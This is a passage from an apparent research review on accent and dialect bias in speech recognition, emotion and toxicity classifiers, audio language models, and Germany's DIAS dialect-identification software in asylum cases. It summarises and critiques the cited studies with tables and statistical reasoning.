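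Using Sarvam's system, Kumar and colleagues also found a WER of 57% for patients and 50% for doctors. Patients may have sat further from the phone, and they gave shorter and more broken answers. The rate was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates, but this comparison combines the three languages, and graduates were far more common in the English interviews, which had lower error rates. In English, graduates had a slightly higher rate, at 33% compared with 32%. Only Kannada had a sizeable gap, of about five points.

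Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two recognisers, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, that transcribe speech into the International Phonetic Alphabet instead of words. The speakers were Americans from six regions and L2 speakers living in the United States, whom the corpus labels Latino or Asian. Both systems made more errors for the L2 groups than for almost every regional group. For Latino speakers, the phoneme error rate was 5.7 points above the overall average with ZIPA and 6.3 points above with WhisperIPA.

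Saha and colleagues had no human transcriptions of the sounds, so they used a program to generate reference pronunciations from the spelling. If someone pronounced "this" as "dis" and the recogniser correctly wrote a "d", the "d" counted as an error. When they stopped counting substitutions between similar sounds, the excess error for Latino speakers fell to 3.7 and 3.4 points. At least a third of the apparent gap may therefore come from counting accurate transcriptions of an accent as errors.

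### The distance between a speaker's first language and English

An average error-rate gap for second-language speakers does not show which of them are most affected. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tests whether recognisers make more errors when the speaker's first language is less like English. It uses a published score of linguistic distance that runs from 0, for identical languages, to 100, for unrelated ones. The recognisers tested are the small and large versions of Whisper and two Conformer models from NVIDIA, Parakeet and Canary.

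| Corpus | Recordings | Hours | Accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | 2,015 | 15.5 | 17 |
| Fair-Speech | 26,471 | 54.5 | 27 |
| L2-ARCTIC | 26,867 | 27.1 | 6 |
| EdAcc | 17,965 | 32.7 | 20 |
| ALLSSTAR | 699 | 20.9 | 22 |
| AfriSpeech-200 | 6,318 | 18.8 | 108 |

Cheng and colleagues first analysed each corpus separately, averaging the WER over speakers with the same L1. Error rates generally rose with linguistic distance in every corpus except Fair-Speech. The relationship was clearest in the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same text. Distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation between the language averages, depending on the corpus, recogniser and measure of error. Because these are averages, distance would explain much less of the difference between individual speakers.

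They then combined the corpora in a mixed-effects model, which gives each corpus its own baseline error rate:

ln(expected WER) = β₀ + β₁ × distance + adjustment for the corpus

For the small Whisper model, β₁ was 0.41, so each additional unit of distance raises the expected WER by about 50% (e^0.41 ≈ 1.5). The unit is probably the whole range from the closest language to the most distant, because Cheng and colleagues rescaled distance to run from 0 to 1 in their first analysis. If the unit were one point on the 100-point scale, a language 50 points from English would have an error rate hundreds of millions of times higher, which is impossible. If the unit is the whole range, a recogniser with a WER of 10% for native English speakers would have one of about 15% for speakers of the most distant languages.

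The effect was statistically significant for all four recognisers, but the published standard error of 0.016 is probably too small. The statistical model adjusts for the corpus but not for the speaker or first language, so it treats thousands of recordings by people with the same few first languages as independent evidence. L2-ARCTIC, for example, has nearly 27,000 recordings but only six accents.

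In Fair-Speech, by contrast, speakers whose L1 was more distant from English had lower error rates, and distance explained 2% to 31% of the variation. Everyone in this corpus was recruited in the United States, and many of the L2 speakers may sound almost American. Cheng and colleagues asked four people to tell the L1 and L2 speakers apart by ear. The listeners were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only two did significantly better than chance. The L1 speakers are also diverse, so English dialects may affect error rates more than L2 accents do in this corpus.

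#### Embeddings and error rates

To see how the recognisers represent these speakers, Cheng and colleagues measured the cosine distance at each layer between each L2 speaker's recording and the centroid of all recordings by native English speakers. In both Whisper models, recordings by people whose first languages are more distant from English lay further from the centroid. This correlation became clear in the early to middle layers and persisted to the last. In plots of the small model's embeddings, speakers grouped by L1 more strongly in deeper layers. Recordings further from the centroid also tended to have a higher WER. The researchers conclude that recognisers preserve accent differences that they should even out.

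Differences between the corpora could produce some of this pattern. The centroid combines native speakers from all the corpora, so a corpus with few native speakers has little influence on it. Its L2 recordings may then be far from the centroid because of the microphone or the type of speech, and the same factors may make those recordings harder to transcribe.

The results for Canary suggest that separating speakers by L1 does not have to cause errors. Like Parakeet's, its embedding distances followed linguistic distance closely, but they correlated less strongly with WER. Canary's error rates were also generally the least affected by the speaker's L1. However, Metzger and colleagues found that a different version, Canary-Qwen, did 6.7 points worse on Cantonese accents than an older Whisper model.

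All the results have other limits. The L2 speakers were mostly from Europe and East Asia, the study did not control for English proficiency, and a different measure of linguistic distance might give different results.

### Sound and grammar in African American English

A dialect can cause errors through its grammar as well as its sounds. To separate the two, Mojarad and Tang studied one feature of each kind in African American English. The sound feature was consonant cluster reduction, as in "tes" for "test", which also occurs in other varieties of English. The grammatical feature was the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "She happy". The dialect's rules allow this only where standard English allows a contraction such as "she's".

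Mojarad and Tang took 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between two pauses) by 223 African American speakers from interviews recorded in seven places between 1966 and 2019. Some utterances contained only a word whose consonant cluster could be reduced, some only a place where "is" or "are" could be left out, and some both. Within each set, they compared utterances that had the dialect feature with those that had the standard form. Their statistical models allowed for differences between speakers and for age and gender.

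They tested five recognisers. Two used Kaldi, an older toolkit with separate acoustic and language models, and differed mainly in the amount of training data. The others were the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and the smallest English-only version of Whisper.

| Recogniser | Overall WER | Odds ratio for transcribing the word exactly, full versus reduced cluster | Rise in WER with a reduced cluster | Rise in WER with a null copula |
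|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | 0.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 0.3 points | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 1.7 points | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 2.9 points | 13.0 points |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 1.23 | 0.5 points | 11.7 points |

Recognisers were more likely to get a word wrong when its cluster was reduced. With an odds ratio of 2, for example, a recogniser that transcribes 60% of reduced words correctly would transcribe 75% of full ones correctly. But the effect on the whole utterance was small, and in this analysis it was significant only for the large wav2vec 2.0 model. A null copula raised every recogniser's error rate by around ten percentage points or more. When an utterance contained both features, their effects appeared to add up, although the data could not rule out a moderate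 interaction.

The rise of 10 to 14 points is about what one extra error would produce. If a recogniser inserts an "is" that the speaker left out of an eight-word utterance, the WER rises by 12.5 points. This may have happened, especially with Whisper, which chooses words partly by how well they fit the preceding text. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the recognisers wrote at the missing verb.

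Grammar may matter less than the table suggests, and sound may matter more. A program labelled which consonant clusters were reduced. It agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with another on 41%, while the annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Mislabelled words make the reduced and unreduced groups more alike, which shrinks the measured effect of reduction. The labels for the null copula were much more reliable because people had coded or checked them. Speakers may also omit "is" more often when they speak more informally and use other dialect features that the study did not measure. Adjusting for the speaker does not remove this variation within one person's speech.

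The study included no white speakers, so it cannot show what share of the error gap between Black and white Americans comes from either feature. It shows how much harder an utterance is to recognize when the feature is present. Reduced clusters are very common in African American English and the null copula is less so, so a small effect on many words could matter as much in total as a large effect on a few utterances. Cluster reduction is only one of many differences in pronunciation.

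This helps reconcile the results with those of Koenecke and colleagues. They compared identical phrases, which excluded differences in grammar, so the remaining gap must have come from how the phrases sounded, including the speakers' accents, their voices and the recording conditions. The null copula may add further errors when people choose their own words.

Studies of other varieties also differ on how much pronunciation contributes to errors. Mojarad and Tang describe a 2025 study of Newcastle English in which pronunciation accounted for most errors, and local vocabulary and grammar also contributed. They also cite a 2024 study of Dutch and Mandarin by Feng, Halpern, Kudina and Scharenborg, who found that differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the bias between groups of speakers, and that a remedy has to suit both the language and the type of recogniser. The rest of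 the bias could come from other differences in how people speak, such as speed and hesitation, or from the recogniser. The comparison of phoneme embeddings in American English showed that a group's sounds can be more scattered without being shifted.

### Does the encoded accent cause the errors?

Recognisers make more errors on accented speech, and the gap on identical phrases shows that differences in sound are enough to produce these errors. This does not show that recognisers fail because their embeddings contain information about accent. An unusual pronunciation might both move an embedding away from the native speakers' centroid and make the word harder to recognise, without either effect causing the other. The correlations Cheng and colleagues found fit this explanation as well as a causal one.

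Among the three recognisers that Bourrel and colleagues tested, those that encoded accent more clearly had smaller gaps in WER. The opposite would be expected if encoding accent were itself the problem. The table gives two WER gaps for each model and a score for how well a probe identified five English accents in Common Voice, where guessing scores about 0.19 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Recogniser | Best accent probe | Indian and other South Asian versus English accents | Native Spanish versus native English speakers |
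|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 0.70 | 3.2 points | 2.7 points |
| HuBERT large | 0.65 | 9.3 points | 8.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 0.54 | 16.4 points | 11.0 points |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Whisper was trained on far more varied data than the others. Still, a recogniser can retain a lot of information about accent and have a fairly small gap in error rates between accents.

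Changing the embeddings is a more direct test. Bourrel and colleagues tried moving one group's embeddings towards another's, but this closed only a small part of the gap. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tried removing accent information from a wav2vec 2.0 model. He found eight directions in the third layer from which a probe could identify seven accents with 96.3% accuracy, and halved each embedding's component along them. The gap between the best and worst accents rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points, and the average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%.

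Parekh concludes that removing accent makes the disparity worse because the same directions also help to distinguish speech sounds. That explanation is plausible, but a change of 0.4 points is too small to support it. With 100 recordings per accent, and assuming about ten words in each, the change is four words in a thousand. The result does show that halving the accent component does not reduce the gap.

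Parekh also added inaudible noise to the recordings, designed to cause errors while pushing the embeddings along the accent directions. This widened the gap to 31.8 points. Noise that pushed the embeddings along eight random directions widened it to 30.9 points, so most of the increase was not specific to the accent directions.

In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) estimated the average shift that each accent causes in the embeddings of language models that accept speech as input. Correcting for this shift at individual layers, without retraining, consistently lowered the word error rate across eight accents. The shift therefore probably causes some of the errors in these models.

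There is good evidence that accent causes recognition errors, but much weaker evidence that a removable accent component in the embeddings causes them. In the experiments, this component seemed to contribute little, and the amount varied between models. Its true contribution could be larger, because adding a fixed vector and shrinking a few directions are both crude interventions.

### What the errors cost speakers

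Most research on this subject examines recognisers rather than the people who use them. Of the 44 papers on speech recognition and African American English that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, 31 came from machine learning and language processing and 11 from human–computer interaction.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, including speakers of African American, Caribbean, Creole and Native American varieties of English. When the technology failed to recognize their speech, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the survey offered more detailed options, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down. Just over half said that voice technology excluded their culture, ethnicity or race.

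Some respondents described changing their accent on purpose. One from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Others blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault, and a respondent in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

The survey did not include speakers of mainstream American English, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants, so it cannot show how much of this burden is due to dialect. The researchers recruited people through flyers, advertisements and personal contacts, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Half of the respondents ticked "stop using technology" as a way of coping. Since all of them were regular users, many probably meant that they gave up on a particular occasion. Three-quarters said they would provide voice recordings to improve the systems.

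## Judging emotion, toxicity and speakers from voice

Whether a caller sounds angry or a remark is offensive depends partly on the listener, unlike whether a clip is a deepfake. Developers train emotion and toxicity classifiers on labels that people chose, so dialect can affect the results through those labels as well as through the encoder.

Biased labels also hide the errors they cause. Suppose a data set has 1,000 clips in each of two dialects, and 100 clips in each dialect are abusive. Annotators correctly label all the abusive clips, but also label 5% of the harmless clips in dialect A and 20% of those in dialect B as abusive. A classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly would appear to make no errors, yet it would flag 45 harmless clips in A and 180 in B. Only better labels, for example from people who speak the dialect, would reveal these errors.

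### Pitch and rhythm

People express emotion partly through pitch, loudness and speed, but languages also use these features for other purposes. In Mandarin, for example, the pitch contour of a syllable helps determine which word it is. A classifier trained to recognize emotion in one language may therefore mistake an ordinary feature of another language for emotion.

In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured these features in acted Mandarin, German and English. Across the three languages, anger raised average pitch by 4.8 semitones above neutral speech and happiness by 4.6, while sadness hardly changed it. Happy speech had the highest average pitch in Mandarin, and angry speech had the highest in German and English, although the differences in English were not statistically significant.

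Gender and language together accounted for 86% of the variation in average pitch that emotion did not explain, but language contributed only about 4 percentage points of that. For the highest pitch in each sentence, language accounted for about 14%. These are rough estimates, because there were only three languages and the German recordings came from one man.

### Emotion recognition across languages

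Geng and colleagues then trained classifiers to label speech as angry, happy, neutral or sad, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They used wav2vec 2.0 encoders pretrained on Chinese or German, compared the layers, and kept the best ones. Each classifier learned from 1,600 recordings in one language. The last column of the table gives the accuracy with adapters, small trainable modules that adjust an encoder without retraining all of it.

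| Encoder pretrained on | Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, frozen encoder | Accuracy, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | 91.4% | 93.9% |
| Chinese | German | German | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Chinese | Chinese | German | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| German | German | German | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| German | Chinese | Chinese | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| German | German | Chinese | 52.2% | 56.0% |

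The encoder's pretraining language had little effect on accuracy for German speech and changed it by about seven points for Chinese. The language of the emotional speech used to train the classifier mattered far more. With the Chinese encoder, a classifier identified 98.5% of German emotions when trained on German examples and 62.8% when trained on Chinese ones. The embeddings therefore contained the information needed to recognise emotion in German, but a classifier trained only on Chinese could not use much of it.

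Human listeners coped better with the unfamiliar language. Six Germans who had never learned Chinese identified 91.7% of the emotions in German and 82.6% in Chinese. Six Chinese listeners who had never learned German identified 79.5% in Chinese and 73.3% in German. With so few listeners, the Germans' higher score on Chinese could be chance, but the Chinese listeners still missed the emotion the actor intended about one time in five in their own language.

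Language explains only part of the classifiers' losses. The German corpus has a single actor and the Chinese one has ten speakers, so a classifier trained on German had to handle new voices, including women's, as well as a new language. Its near-perfect score on German may mean that it had learned how one man acts out emotions. Developers sometimes try to weaken this link between voice and emotion by converting training recordings into other people's voices, as in *CO-VADA* (2025). The type of recording also matters. Even classifiers trained on English reached only 62% to 68% on a corpus of improvised English dialogue.

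Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, recorded the same people in two languages to avoid comparing different speakers. Twelve Danish teenagers and twelve Danes aged 55 or over said "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English podcasts placed each of the 384 recordings on two scales, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. The researchers measured how far each result was from the target for the intended emotion.

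They report no significant differences between languages or age groups, but their published tests compare teenagers with older adults within each language and never compare Danish with English. The average distances are similar, at about 0.47 in English and 0.46 in Danish. But the model barely recognised the emotions in either language, so its results cannot show much about whether language affects recognition. With the targets from the pilot study, a model that rated every recording as neutral would have had an average distance of 0.53. For happy Danish speech, the model's distance was 0.58, worse than the 0.50 that a neutral rating would have given.

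In both studies, the correct answer was the emotion the speaker was trying to convey. Most practical systems rely on an observer's judgment instead, and observers may misread a dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined this in tweets, and for those with many features of African American English, it used labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Judged against these labels, emotion models wrongly detected anger and disgust more than twice as often in African American English as in General American English. The study covers written text, but an emotion system that transcribes speech first would use a similar text model.

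### Toxicity in transcripts and in audio

A company that moderates voice chat can transcribe the speech and run a text classifier on the transcript, but this discards the tone of voice and adds transcription errors, which are more common for some accents. It can instead train a classifier directly on speech embeddings, which preserve the tone but also the accent.

Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, compared the two approaches on 1,954 short English and Spanish clips. Three people per language judged whether each clip was toxic and whether it mentioned a group such as women, Muslims or Black people. They also corrected the automatic transcripts, 21% of which had errors. The researchers then tested four classifiers:

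- ETOX, a list of toxic words
- Detoxify, a neural network trained on written comments
- MuTOX, which uses both the audio and the transcript
- MuTOX-ASR, a version of MuTOX that receives only the transcript

Bell and colleagues mainly tested whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless clips more often when the speaker mentions a group. ETOX and MuTOX-ASR did, while MuTOX had a lower false positive rate on clips that mentioned a group. Correcting the transcripts made the text-based classifiers somewhat more accurate overall but barely changed their false positive rates on these clips. They conclude that improving the classifier would reduce this bias more than improving the transcription.

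The finding about transcripts is more convincing than the case for using audio. Detoxify, which works from text alone, also had a low false positive rate that fell when speakers mentioned a group. MuTOX scored lowest of the four on a measure that combines missed toxicity with false alarms. Its flags were more often correct than those of MuTOX-ASR, so it must have missed more toxic clips to score lower. Some of its advantage on harmless clips may come from flagging less. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

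The study measures how classifiers react to what people talk about, and gives little evidence about how they react to the speaker's dialect. A clip of a white speaker of standard English mentioning Black people counts as a group mention, but a clip of an African American English speaker talking about the weather does not. Because the researchers told annotators not to guess who was speaking, annotators usually marked clips with reclaimed slurs, including those in African American English, as impossible to judge. The transcript result may not hold for dialects either, since the 21% error rate is an average over all speakers.

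### African American English in toxicity scores

Research on written text gives much better evidence about dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the main findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech data sets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so at least some of the bias came from labelling. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

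A filter trained on labels with both kinds of error may delete harmless posts by Black users and leave up abuse directed at them. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a filter less sensitive, so that it deletes fewer harmless posts by speakers of a dialect, also leaves those speakers less protected from abuse.

*How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes, so choosing another threshold for all messages would not remove the gap.

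Dialect can make a filter block too much or too little. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated requests to image generators into several English dialects, keeping the meaning the same. One filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was close to the rate for standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower, at about 8%. Another filter, OMod, caught less of the toxic content when it was in dialect.

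Some of the bias against written dialect may disappear when speech is transcribed. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found that the toxicity model Detoxify scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76. A speech recogniser would normally write both in standard spelling, so someone who pronounced the words the second way would avoid the higher score. Differences in grammar and vocabulary would remain in the transcript.

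Resende and colleagues also scored transcripts of spoken interviews, comparing African Americans from several cities with white speakers from central Ohio. They counted how many expressions in each sentence appeared in a dictionary of African American English. Sentences with more of these expressions received higher toxicity scores from Google's Perspective and from two versions of Detoxify, even after the researchers adjusted for grammar and types of word. The speaker's race made no significant difference to the scores.

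These results are compatible because both groups used the listed expressions about equally often, at nearly one per sentence. The dictionary probably includes many expressions that white Ohioans also use, so the count is a poor measure of dialect. The interviews are therefore good evidence that certain expressions raise toxicity scores, but weak evidence about how toxicity classifiers score Black and white speakers.

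None of these studies ran a toxicity classifier on the voices of people with different dialects. In a direct test, speakers of several dialects would record the same harmless sentences, and researchers would count how often a speech classifier flagged each group's recordings. The test could then use sentences the speakers chose themselves, so that it also covered dialect grammar and vocabulary. Annotators would need to know the dialects, or the test would repeat the labelling problem.

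### Language models that accept speech

Some language models now accept spoken questions directly. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can compare error rates between accents. Requests for a story or advice have no correct answer, so researchers can only measure whether the responses differ. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) measures both by keeping the words the same, changing the accent or emotion of the voice, and scoring comprehension separately from the tone and length of the reply.

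#### Questions with a correct answer

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, using synthetic voices in seven accents. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models, averaged over a male and a female voice.

| Language and accent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemma 3n E4B |
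|---|---|---|---|
| English, American | 81.0% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| English, British | 81.1% | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| English, Indian | 80.3% | 61.6% | 58.4% |
| Chinese, Beijing | 64.8% | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| Chinese, Northeastern | 64.6% | 42.6% | 35.3% |
| Korean, Seoul | 63.4% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Korean, Jeolla | 62.5% | 44.8% | 36.0% |

The accuracy gap between English and the other languages was 15 to 25 points, while accents within a language differed by about three points at most. Reversing the order of the answer options often changed accuracy more than changing the accent did. Models sometimes answered the same question differently in another accent, but the resulting gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

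The small accent gaps probably understate the problem for real speakers. The voices came from software given a written instruction to use a particular accent, and the speech was very clear. For 91% of the English clips, at least one of two speech recognisers transcribed every word correctly, whereas real second-language speech causes far more errors. Wei and colleagues also cloned the voices of three real people with American, British and Indian accents and found similar patterns, but three speakers cannot represent the range of accents in English.

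They also had two of the models transcribe each question before answering it. The answers then varied less with accent, presumably because the transcript contains the words but not the accent. This helps only if the transcript is accurate, which is less likely for the speakers who most need it.

#### Advice and character judgements

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played recordings of non-native English speakers to 12 models and gave them requests without a correct answer. Each model was asked to suggest hobbies, write a story about an imaginary person, describe the speaker as a luxury shopper, cast the speaker in a show, or assess the speaker as a job candidate. Another language model extracted details such as occupation, budget or recommended pay from the responses. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of the details in a sample.

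The researchers then compared how often each detail appeared for each accent. If P_g(v) is the share of responses to group g that contain the value v, and P̄(v) is the average of those shares over all G groups, the score is:

nTVD = 100 × (average over groups of ½ Σ |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|) / (1 − 1/G)

A score of 0 means that every group received the same mix of responses, and 100 means that no two groups shared any response. Suppose a model recommends cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of another, and hiking to the rest of each group. The average share for cooking is 50%, so each group differs from the average by 10 points on both hobbies. Half the sum of these differences is 0.1. Dividing by ½, the largest possible value for two groups, gives 0.2, or a score of 20.

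The main accent test used 406 speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, covering six first languages. A second test used 24 speakers from L2-ARCTIC, who each read the same 400 sentences. The table gives the average score over the 12 models and the number of models whose responses differed significantly between accents.

| Task | Archive, average score | Archive, significant | L2-ARCTIC, average score | L2-ARCTIC, significant |
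|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 | 8.3 | 7 of 12 |
| Describe a shopper | 11.7 | 3 of 12 | 6.3 | 8 of 12 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6 of 12 | 6.0 | 7 of 12 |
| Cast an actor | 8.3 | 3 of 12 | 4.6 | 9 of 12 |
| Assess a candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 | 2.0 | 7 of 12 |

Accent affected the responses of many models, and models with high scores on one set of recordings tended to have high scores on the other (rank correlation 0.76). The size of the effect is less clear. The archive has one recording from each of about 68 speakers per accent, so the mix of responses would differ somewhat between groups by chance, even if a model ignored accent. For hobbies, Gemma 3n E2B scored 16.4 in the archive but showed no significant difference between accents, while Step-Audio 2 mini scored 5.6 and did show a significant difference.

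The wording of the requests also matters. The hobby request included an instruction to use the "implicit context from the audio", which encourages the model to draw conclusions from the voice. The job assessment was about the candidate's interview response, but the recordings were of people reading sentences that did not mention qualifications or experience. Most models gave nearly everyone medium competence and average pay. Four of them scored exactly zero in the archive, and Lin and colleagues warn that such a result may reflect a stock answer rather than fair treatment. Real interview answers could produce larger differences.

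A different response is not necessarily worse. Suggesting a different hobby to a Korean speaker may be harmless or even welcome, but recommending lower pay because of an accent would be discrimination. The accent scores measure only how much the responses differ, not which group a model favours. Every speaker in the accent tests had learned English as a second language, so the results also cannot show whether these speakers get worse advice or lower pay recommendations than native speakers.

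## Dialect recognition software in German asylum decisions

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) decides asylum claims, and many applicants have no passport. Since 2017, BAMF has used a program called DIAS (Dialektidentifizierungsassistent, or dialect identification assistant) to estimate an applicant's dialect from a short recording. Officials treat the result as a clue to the applicant's origin. Beck (2026), in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?*, describes Germany as the only country that actively uses such software.

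Linguists have written language analyses for Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees since 1998, according to the federal government's *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2018). Most official figures on DIAS, the office's dialect recognition software, come from the government's written answers to members of parliament. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* (2024) attributes the move to software to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian. DIAS became standard procedure at every branch office in 2018.

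### From phone call to interview

The office uses DIAS on applicants over 14 who have no valid passport or whose documents look doubtful. When the applicant files the claim, a member of staff dials an internal number and asks the applicant to describe a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for about two minutes. DIAS compares the recording with statistical models of the dialects it covers and produces a list of probabilities, such as Beck's example of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. If the speech fits none of its models, DIAS returns "other language" or "other dialect".

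The result goes into the applicant's file, and the official who conducts the asylum interview uses it to prepare questions about origin. If it conflicts with the applicant's account, the official must raise the conflict and let the applicant respond. In exceptional cases, the office can then order a linguist's analysis of a new recording.

DIAS runs on licensed software, Nuance Speech Suite. Beck lists its methods as i-vectors (compact numerical summaries of how a recording's sounds differ from the average), statistics on how often each phoneme occurs, and analysis of syntax. These methods are older than the pretrained encoders in most current speech classifiers, so measurements made on XLS-R or Whisper do not directly apply to DIAS.

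### Recognition rates and volumes

The government publishes a "recognition rate", the share of test recordings that DIAS assigns correctly. The figures below come from two Bundesregierung documents, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023).

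| Date | Arabic dialects | Dari and Farsi | Pashto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | about 80% | not covered | not covered |
| August 2022 | about 85% | 73.07% | 77.7% |
| November 2023 | about 87% | no new figure | no longer covered |

The Arabic models cover the Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi, Levantine and Maghrebi dialects. The office added Dari, Farsi and Pashto in July 2022 and dropped Pashto in April 2023. It was also planning a Kurdish model in 2022, but Beck's June 2026 list of current models does not include one. Beck reports that the office now describes its rate as "up to 85%", slightly below the 2023 figure.

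The number of tests rose from 9,923 in 2020 to 15,052 in 2021 and 29,632 in 2022, with another 22,947 in the first half of 2023. The software cost about €3.8 million between 2017 and 2021, and about €55 per test in 2021.

When asked for error rates by dialect, the government replied that no error rate exists, because a DIAS result is only an indication of origin. But DIAS has an error rate however officials use its results, and a recognition rate of 87% means that it got the dialect wrong in 13% of the test recordings. The government has not said whether those recordings resembled the ones made in asylum cases, in which applicants describe a picture over the phone. Any difference could matter a great deal, since the classifier of German regional accents that Perez-Toro and colleagues trained on read speech did no better than guessing on spontaneous speech.

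### Differences between nationalities

The government publishes how often DIAS results failed to support applicants' claims about their origin. These figures are not error rates, because they may include cases in which the claim was false.

| Recorded nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 9.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
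| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | under 10 cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| All nationalities | 21.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

DIAS appears to be more accurate for some dialects than for others. In 2021, only 4.5% of results for Moroccans failed to support their stated origin, so the error rate for truthful Moroccans was unlikely to be much higher. But the recognition rate at the time implied errors in at least 15% of recordings. If that rate is an average across Arabic dialects, errors must have been more common for some dialects other than Moroccan.

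It is harder to tell which groups had more errors. The high Syrian figure could reflect software mistakes or false claims. Syrians were much more likely than Moroccans to receive protection, so more people had a reason to pose as Syrian. Sudanese Arabic has no model of its own, and the government does not state which result counts as support for a Sudanese applicant.

The groups may also be very small. Yemenis took about 50 of the tests in 2020, yet the government withheld their results because it had fewer than ten on record. The jump from 8.7% to 72.2% would result from 2 cases out of 23 followed by 13 out of 18. Staff enter the outcomes by hand, and the government warns that the data have limited reliability.

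The training data are uneven. Of the 13,441 Arabic recordings the government listed in 2022, half were Levantine and only 1,158 were Iraqi. There were 1,759 recordings in Farsi, the Persian of Iran, and 614 in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. Unless the developers corrected for this imbalance, the software is more likely to label an unclear recording of an Afghan as Farsi than an unclear recording of an Iranian as Dari.

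### Dialect and nationality

Even a program that always recognised the dialect correctly would not establish what the office must determine under refugee law, which is an applicant's country of nationality or, for stateless people, the country where they used to live. Manzotti points out that nationality is a legal status, whereas speech reflects where a person grew up and whom they talked to. Guidance from the EU's asylum agency also treats language analysis as evidence of where someone has lived for a long time, not of nationality.

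The two come apart in several common situations:

- Borders rarely follow dialects. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so a Lebanese applicant posing as a Syrian would pass. Many people in eastern Syria speak dialects close to Iraqi Arabic and could fail.
- Families move. The child of Afghan refugees in Tehran may be an Afghan citizen who speaks Iranian Farsi. Others pick up features of new dialects during years in transit.
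- Parents may speak different dialects, and their children may mix them.
- People adjust their speech to the listener. An Arabic speaker in a government office may shift towards the standard language or a more prestigious dialect, or towards that of an interpreter.

A Syrian Kurd who takes the test in Arabic may be speaking a second language, and language identification systems often misidentify accented speech as a different language. The office replies that it uses DIAS only on people who speak a dialect the software covers. Beck objects that the office cannot always know this in advance, because it runs the test to find out which dialect a person speaks.

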